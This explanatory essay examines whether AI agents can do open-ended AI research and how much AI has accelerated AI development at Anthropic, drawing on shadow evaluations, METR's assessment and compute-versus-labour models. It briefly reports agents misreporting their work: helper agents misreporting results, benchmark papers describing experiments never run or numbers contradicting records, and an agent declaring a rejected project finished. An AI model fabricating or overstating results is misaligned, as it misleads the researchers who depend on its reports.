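In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether engineering skill is enough. In most tests, AI agents try to improve a score that a program can check, which leaves out much of research. Conference reviewers can judge open-ended work, but not very reliably. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked an author from each submission to review the agent's paper. They call this a shadow evaluation.

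For one question, the agent had to find out whether it could break a language model's personality down into traits, such as formality or caution, and control each trait by changing the model's parameters.

The other question concerned TabPFN, a model that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows. A hospital might use it to predict diagnoses from patient records. If the hospital's patients change, the model may become less accurate, and nobody will notice until the true diagnoses arrive. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the hospital merely recorded patients' weights in different units.

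Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, open-source scaffolding that lets a model delegate work to helper agents. Each had internet access, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate GPU credits, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. The agents could get reviews of their drafts from another copy of the model and from three outside AI services.

The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. One of them repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The researchers fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline and asked for more readable drafts, but didn't help with the experiments. Nine of the eleven coauthors who had predicted what would go wrong expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

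Both reviewers rejected the papers:

| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The reviewers liked the agents' initial ideas, which resembled their own early approaches, but the agents tested them poorly. They used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on an idea as soon as a test failed. Because they tried the most ambitious ideas first, they were left with the least interesting. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration, but after five hours it settled on the first method that looked promising and ignored the others. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although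 it had more than 100 hours left.

The alarm agent then claimed that no signal from inside the model could detect the problem. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "proof by example", though in his experience the signals the agent tried don't work. The agent's final alarm used only the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial data, beating two established methods, but only 0.60 on real data.

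Sutskever's account of research taste helps explain what the agents lacked. He told Patel that a researcher needs a strong belief about how things should work, because an experiment that contradicts a correct idea may contain a bug. Someone who always trusts the data will abandon good ideas. Such a belief can also keep a researcher working on a bad idea for years, so it is useful only to people whose beliefs are mostly right.

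The agents handled criticism badly. Across fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. But it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They needed to redesign the experiments, but instead they narrowed their claims and added caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review service, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

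The agents had enough money left to start again. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* puts their spending at $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected its work again. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

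### How much two rejections can show

Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether Claude or OpenClaw was to blame. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It used most of the money to try different ideas and had little left for a large test of the best one. It found a suitable real dataset, but its experiments were too small and it contributed nothing new. Since this agent spent too quickly and the Claude agents spent too little, the common weakness seems to be poor project planning rather than excessive caution.

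Two questions are a very small sample. Agents that could answer half of all such questions well would still fail on two random ones a quarter of the time, and agents that could answer 75% would fail on both about 6% of the time. The reasons for the failures are more informative than the number of failures. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team in AI as Normal Technology, reports that they spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs.

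The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Nobody tested human researchers under the same six-day limit. The original authors had worked for months, so a person with only six days might also have failed, though probably not with most of the budget unspent.

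Better agent software might help. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, cites experts who think tighter controls on the agents would solve some of the problems. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the software, but it had little success. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the agents had done in their research. Letting the model reason for longer did improve the writing and the literature reviews.

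A larger test also went badly for the agents, but for partly different reasons. For the benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for following up their own work in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. These failures are weak evidence that ideas are the bottleneck, because the scientists had already chosen the research directions and inventing results is a failure of execution. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases of helper agents misreporting results, but the main agent caught all of them.

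In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Maier concludes that they checked work reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas. About two thirds of them ran on Claude models, which may partly explain why they had so few. Sutskever thinks that pre-trained models are all much alike because companies train them on the same data. He also expects diminishing returns from copies of a single researcher, even a very good one, because research needs people who think differently. If he is right, a company that adds hundreds of thousands of AI researchers will increase its labour much more than its supply of new ideas.

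### Anthropic's evidence on judgement

Anthropic has reported more encouraging results, but the company selected the cases, its models made the suggestions, and another of its models judged them.

Anthropic studied sessions in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, made the better choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

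Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these numbers don't show that the models have better judgement than the researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong at one decision in five, combining the two percentages implies that the model would do better at about 29% of decisions. It would do better at more than half only if the researchers went wrong at more than two thirds. This calculation is rough because Anthropic doesn't give the 20% figure for each model separately.

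The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments, but it concerns fairly small decisions. The agents in the shadow evaluations made sensible small corrections, such as rerunning an experiment after a criticism, but never reconsidered the whole project. Models could therefore get much better at choosing the next step while remaining poor at choosing what to study.

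Anthropic also had a team of agents work on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The company measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed all the experiments themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

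The agents in this project could check their score after every attempt, while those in the shadow evaluations had no score to check. That difference may matter more than whether a task counts as engineering or research, and it fits Lambert's prediction that AI will automate the measurable parts of research first.

### How much past progress came from ideas

No one seems to have cleanly separated how much new ideas and execution each contribute to AI progress. Gundlach and colleagues come closest. On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 72% of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, about 16% to the correction to the scaling law, and about 12% to everything else. This supports the ideas view, since one idea from 2017 apparently mattered more than all the others together.

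But the Transformer's full benefit depended on a great deal of execution. At 2017 compute levels, a modern Transformer would have been about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, well below its advantage at 2023 levels. Companies got the larger benefit by scaling up training runs, which required chips and engineering but not another idea as important as the Transformer.

For the same reason, progress can look fast even when nobody has new ideas. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of two.

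Tuning makes the split even less certain. Researchers long thought SGD, an older optimizer, was inherently worse than the newer Adam for training Transformers, but later work found settings that nearly closed the gap. LSTMs might have similarly good settings that nobody has found, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs. If so, some of the credit given to the Transformer would belong to the people who tuned it.

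Anthropic argues from the history of AI that judgement matters less than people think. Ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI systems are already good at this, so they could speed up progress a great deal even if they never develop good research taste. The argument is convincing for the next year or two but weaker over a decade, because much of the incremental work since 2017 has built on the Transformer, and the gains from that work may shrink if nobody finds another such idea.

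Anthropic also reports that AI has given its staff far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. Sutskever's complaint that there are too few ideas is about ideas that could change the field, so it is consistent with Anthropic's account. A company can have thousands of proposals but very few of that kind, in which case the scarce skill is telling them apart.

### Learning judgement from cheap experiments

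Researchers develop judgement partly by predicting the results of experiments and then checking whether they were right. Someone who needs two months to build each experiment gets six results a year. If AI cuts this to a week, the same person could get about 50, so faster engineering might also improve judgement. This only works if the laboratory has the chips to run the experiments and the researcher has time to think about the results. Lessons from small models may also be wrong for large ones.

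AI systems might learn judgement too. Anthropic suggests that models may lack research taste for a while and then acquire it, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. Reinforcement learning could teach it if a grader could reliably recognise good research. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations correctly rejected both of the agents' papers, which is promising, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Practice without further training may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which leading models took notes on a complex board game but hadn't improved after 30 attempts.

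Even excellent judgement wouldn't remove the need for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only when there is enough training compute to take advantage of them. Automated researchers could then greatly improve the algorithms, but most of the gains in the models would have to wait until the company had a larger cluster.

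## What happened when AI took over much of the coding

For years nobody could test these three views directly, because no laboratory could speed up engineering greatly without changing anything else. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents came close to doing this. If engineering was the main limit, progress should have sped up by nearly as much as engineering did. If chips were the limit, researchers should have written more code, waited longer for GPUs and made only slightly faster progress. If good ideas were the limit, laboratories should have finished many more experiments without getting much better models.

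The effect of automated coding on AI research is hard to separate from other changes. The models that write code also interpret results and suggest experiments, and AI companies bought far more chips over the same period. Most of the evidence also comes from companies that sell these models.

### How much engineering AI took over

Anthropic has published the most figures. It says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

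Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code. Some of that code also does work that people probably wouldn't have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

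Other figures suggest that the extra code usually works. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions and counted a success only if the user didn't have to correct anything. One of these tasks was finding the debugging flag that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, which took Claude about two hours. Anthropic thinks a person would have needed two or three days.

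Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Production code has much less room for improvement. Meta's GPUs already ran at 41% of their peak speed when training Llama 3, so even perfect code could have done the same calculations only about 2.4 times as fast.

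Writing most of the code is also different from leading the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

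OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, but notes that this counts the work people hand to agents and doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed human help.

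In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading is compatible with the 3.1 workdays, because a company can give its agents more work without the agents getting better at research. But it makes the milestone weaker evidence that research itself has sped up.

The best outside measurement concerns ordinary software. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each accepted change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write it without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up each person's hours for each day they contributed. A total above 24 hours means the person produced more than anyone could have written by hand in a day.

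| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | Share worth 12 hours or more | Share worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2% in the first row is only two days of work, so the rise from about 1% in late 2025 to 8% within two quarters is more informative. But on 75% of the days in the last period, the contributors produced less than 12 hours' worth of work.

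For a typical change, the highest of the three AI models' estimates of the hours was 2.5 times the lowest. The estimates matched closely on which changes were larger, so the trend is more reliable than the absolute number of hours. Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

Even allowing for a lot of exaggeration, AI had clearly spared engineers a great deal of work by the middle of 2026. It is harder to find out whether the models then improved faster.

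### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that recorded programmers' screens, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, investigating whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was about to stop it. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

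The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it saw. The data included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms and chips had become, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but not about some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide information. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or the unreleased models.

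In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement for much of the argument, and METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret some of the evidence.

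METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public for the first time, though it isn't obvious which answer would have suited the company. A high figure might attract investors, but it could also encourage regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the industry to slow down.

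METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that a program or another model can grade. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. After October 2025, the score of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the models would improve about as much in one year as they previously had in two.

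Some people had expected less. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had predicted that progress in 2026 would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast.

### How certain the doubling is

The confidence interval covers only one way of analysing the data. Lorica reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and that including models from other companies reduced the acceleration to 1.4. Acceleration is hard to measure partly because capability scores have no natural unit. Going from 150 to 160 may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 140 to 150, and changing the scale can turn a steady rise into an accelerating one.

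The baseline is uncertain too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's concern that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. AI systems may also have improved less on messy work than on the tasks in the index. The agents in the shadow evaluations could do excellent engineering and still write poor papers, and a test with a checkable answer would have measured only the engineering.

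Outsiders also can't see the models that provide much of the evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimated acceleration of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding newer models raised the estimate to METR's 1.9. Zvi thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single large jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before.

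*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which gave different estimates of how much AI was speeding up research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

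The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but a factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have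 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Doubling is a reasonable central estimate, but it comes from one company and mostly one kind of task. A 1.1-fold acceleration would barely support the engineering view, while a 2.9-fold acceleration would support it strongly.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute each year, but it had been doing so before October 2025 as well. Growth at the old rate can't explain why models began to improve faster.

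METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, so outsiders can check only what it would imply. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic's progress without AI would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

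METR's interviewees said that people still directed the research and used AI mostly as an assistant to speed it up, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He thinks AI has sped up Anthropic's research, but couldn't say precisely by how much. He defended the redactions by arguing that explaining the speed-up would help others copy it, and said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

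METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data. A laboratory may see no compute bottleneck ahead because it expects to buy all the compute it needs, so the finding doesn't mean that chips had stopped mattering.

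### The case that compute did much of the work

Karthik Tadepalli (2026) replied to METR on 28 November in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The reply's central argument is that when a laboratory's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments, since each idea is useless until someone tests it. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but hadn't ruled out R&D compute.

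He uses Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute. Suppose a laboratory has bought GPUs until the next one is only just worth its price, and AI then makes its researchers twice as productive. Under the formula, another GPU becomes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as valuable as before, so the laboratory buys more. It stops when it has twice as many GPUs, because the ratio of compute to labour, counting the productivity gain, is then the same as at the start. Progress doubles, with a factor of 1.46 from labour and 1.37 from compute.

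On a logarithmic scale, labour gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI:

| Cause | Share of the acceleration | Factor if progress doubled |
|---|---|---|
| AI making staff more productive | 0.80 × 0.55 = 44% | 1.36 |
| Extra R&D compute | 0.80 × 0.45 = 36% | 1.28 |
| Other causes | 20% | 1.15 |

The three factors multiply to two. On these figures, AI is still the largest single cause of the acceleration, but it accounts for less than half of it.

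METR's interviews offer some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, relays remarks by Anthropic staff. One said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said that researchers were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." The second remark is the clearest statement available that the bottleneck has moved, although it is one person's opinion, relayed through two other writers. If it is typical, engineering did limit this researcher's work before AI took over the coding, and the other two views describe the situation afterwards.

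Tadepalli's result assumes that the price of compute stays constant as the laboratory buys more, which he accepts is probably false. If each extra GPU costs more than the last, the laboratory buys fewer, and AI accounts for more of the combined effect. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional GPU rises about 2.5-fold each time the laboratory doubles its compute. The formula gives about 2.4, so his figure seems right. If labour and compute are complements, the share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold, because researchers then find it harder to do without the extra chips.

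Moving chips to experiments could have cost Anthropic a lot in early 2026. *Anthropic CEO*, an article on the site AI Productivity that relays a CNBC report, quotes Amodei as saying the company planned for tenfold growth and got 80-fold growth, on an annualised basis, in the first quarter. Anthropic couldn't buy and install chips fast enough. Any chips it moved to experiments would have come from customers who were already waiting, so the cost would have included lost revenue as well as rent.

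The shortage is less of a problem for Tadepalli's assumption of a constant price over a whole year. Epoch AI found that the leading laboratories don't use most of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the total supply. They had the money to do so. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Within a few years the laboratories may use so much of the world's supply that they can't grow much faster than chip production, which would make the assumption much worse.

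Anthropic may also have been slow to move compute to experiments. Tadepalli replies that AI could account for 80% of the combined effect only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. He finds this very hard to believe, because dividing up compute is among the company's most important decisions.

The weights on labour and compute are another weak point. METR's estimate would be nearly right if labour mattered much more than compute, but Anthropic's spending suggests that compute matters more. Staff accounted for at most 41% of what it spent on staff and R&D compute in 2025. Using 0.41 as the weight on labour would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to 33% and raise compute's to 47%. However, spending is poor evidence for the weights, because the R&D figure includes final training runs.

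Tadepalli most needs evidence that compute for experiments grew faster than before. Anthropic spent about five times as much on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to the Tom's Hardware estimate, but this total doesn't show how much went to experiments. Tadepalli's figures describe what a sensible company would have done, which may not be what Anthropic did.

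Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. In Tadepalli's model, Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. Without AI, the company wouldn't have wanted the chips, so the full 80% counts as due to AI. But much of the acceleration would also disappear if the company had AI but its compute had stayed on the old trend. METR's figure is more useful for predicting how better AI will affect progress if companies can keep buying chips. Tadepalli's is more useful to a government that wants to know what limiting R&D compute would achieve, which is why he thinks his result favours such limits.

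### How staff can be 12 times as productive when progress only doubles

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, people using the most capable internal model put the figure at about 12 times on average in informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express. This was twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

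These figures don't necessarily contradict a doubling. Cotra calculates that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about METR's estimate. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute keeps growing at its old rate, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

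She adds that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Before AI helped, Anthropic made up for this by hiring at a steady rate. To sustain twice the old rate of progress, it now needs labour to grow faster than hiring allows, so the help from AI has to keep increasing. She guesses that it now needs a roughly tenfold uplift, close to what the employees report. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and stresses that it would be worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

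Cotra's calculation assumes that R&D compute didn't accelerate, while Tadepalli's assumes that it did. The table gives the uplift each account requires, which depends heavily on this assumption. Cotra's row uses her own figures. The other rows use a combined effect of AI and any extra compute that makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast (METR's doubling without the 20% from other causes).

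| Account | Required uplift |
|---|---|
| R&D compute grew in step with the uplift | about 2 |
| R&D compute stayed on trend, Greenblatt's formula | about 4 |
| R&D compute stayed on trend and ideas got harder to find, Cotra | about 10 |
| Staff estimates in October 2026 | about 12 |

Tadepalli's account and the staff estimates are very hard to reconcile. If staff had worked 12 times as fast and R&D compute had kept pace, algorithms would have improved 12 times as fast and the models about eight times as fast, but METR saw nothing like this. Either the company had much less compute for experiments than its researchers could use, or the researchers were much less than 12 times as productive.

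The amount of code provides some independent evidence, but not enough to decide between them. Kwa calculated what eight times as much code per engineer would imply if each line were as useful as before. Every model he tried gave a researcher uplift of more than a factor of two from coding agents alone. This was his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed. Anthropic's warning about counting lines also applies to his assumption.

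Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. An engineer who finishes a job in an hour instead of 12 may then wait three days for a GPU or a colleague's decision.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence because of the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. When METR surveyed technical workers itself, it asked separately about speed and the value of what they produced. METR (2026) still named the difficulty of answering complex quantitative questions as the most severe problem with surveys.

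The question is difficult partly because people change what they do. Suppose an engineer used to spend a week on one important feature. With AI, they finish it in three days, and in the other two days the agents write tests, tidy up old code and build five small tools. These extras would have taken 11 weeks by hand, so the engineer has done 12 weeks of work in one. But if the extras together are worth only half as much as the feature, the week's work is worth 1.5 times as much as before.

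Redwood Research proposes a stricter definition of uplift. An uplift of four would mean that Anthropic valued its AI tools as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had reached this level in the spring. Employees answering a Slack poll probably think of the last few tasks that went well, which are likely to be tasks that suit AI.

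### Why the controlled trials can't settle it

A randomised trial avoids these problems by allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. METR ran one in 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster. The slowdown is now only of historical interest, since the tools dated from early 2025 and couldn't work alone for hours, but the developers' mistake still matters because it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

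METR began a second trial, but it broke down because many developers didn't want to work without AI and refused to take part (METR, 2026). METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several agents at once, and METR couldn't reliably measure how long they had spent on each task.

A trial can miss much of AI's effect if some developers refuse to work without it. Suppose AI makes five developers three times as fast and another five 1.2 times as fast. If the first five refuse to give it up, the trial measures only the others and reports a speedup of 1.2 times, when the average for all ten is 2.1. METR thinks developers probably gained more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) complains that people have nevertheless quoted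 an 18% improvement as the trial's result.

Neither trial took place inside an AI laboratory. A company could run a better one by randomly choosing which projects get its newest internal model a month early, then comparing their progress with that of the other projects. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the trial would measure the progress of whole projects rather than single tasks. The company would have to accept a short delay on half of its projects.

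### Reviewing eight times as much code

Some of the missing productivity probably went into checking code. An engineer who spent eight hours a week in 2024 reading colleagues' changes would need 64 hours to read eight times as much code at the same speed. They can read faster and miss more, leave some of the code unread, or have AI read it.

Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic tested this on past changes and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind previous incidents on its public website. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs, so the review is an improvement, but it would still have missed the other two thirds. Claude may be especially likely to miss mistakes in code that Claude wrote, since the model writing the code and the model reviewing it learned from similar data.

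Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though they don't all agree. This improvement doesn't reduce the work of code review proportionally. If Claude makes as many mistakes per line as a person but writes eight times as much code, reviewers have eight times as many mistakes to find. Claude would have to make one eighth as many mistakes per line to keep the total at its old level.

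Missed mistakes are particularly harmful in research code. A customer will eventually complain about a bug in a website, but a training experiment with a silent bug will still return a plausible number, and the team may use a month of computing power following it up.

People also lose track of work they haven't done themselves. One Anthropic employee described days when everything works and they feel unnecessary, and days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. In 2024, when AI wrote very little code, one of Owen's interviewees had the same worry about delegating it.

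## How engineering shapes which ideas are pursued

Engineering affects the direction of AI research as well as its speed. An idea that runs fast on existing chips and software is easy to test, so researchers test it, scale it up and build on it. An idea that needs new low-level code, or doesn't fit the way engineers divide models among GPUs, may do badly in its first test or never be tested.

Suppose a new layer needs half as much arithmetic as standard attention, but nobody has written a good kernel for it, so the GPU runs it at a tenth of the speed it reaches on attention. If the layer accounts for nearly all the training time, each step takes five times as long. If a researcher trains a model with each layer for 24 hours, the new model will process a fifth as much text as the attention model and will probably perform worse. With a good kernel, it would have processed twice as much. Training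 both on the same amount of text would be fairer, but the new model would then need five days. A team won't want to spend weeks writing a kernel before it knows that the idea works, but it can't easily find out without one.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title term for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at the arithmetic, and deep networks became practical only when researchers turned to GPUs. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs. Software mattered too, because until the mid-1990s most AI researchers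 used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

Hooker also discusses capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to better handle rotated objects and the arrangement of their parts. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. She accepts that it is hard to know whether such an idea would have succeeded on different hardware or just wasn't very good.

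*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already run well, as happened with neural networks on GPUs. But researchers may then neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token.

### An architecture that needed new software

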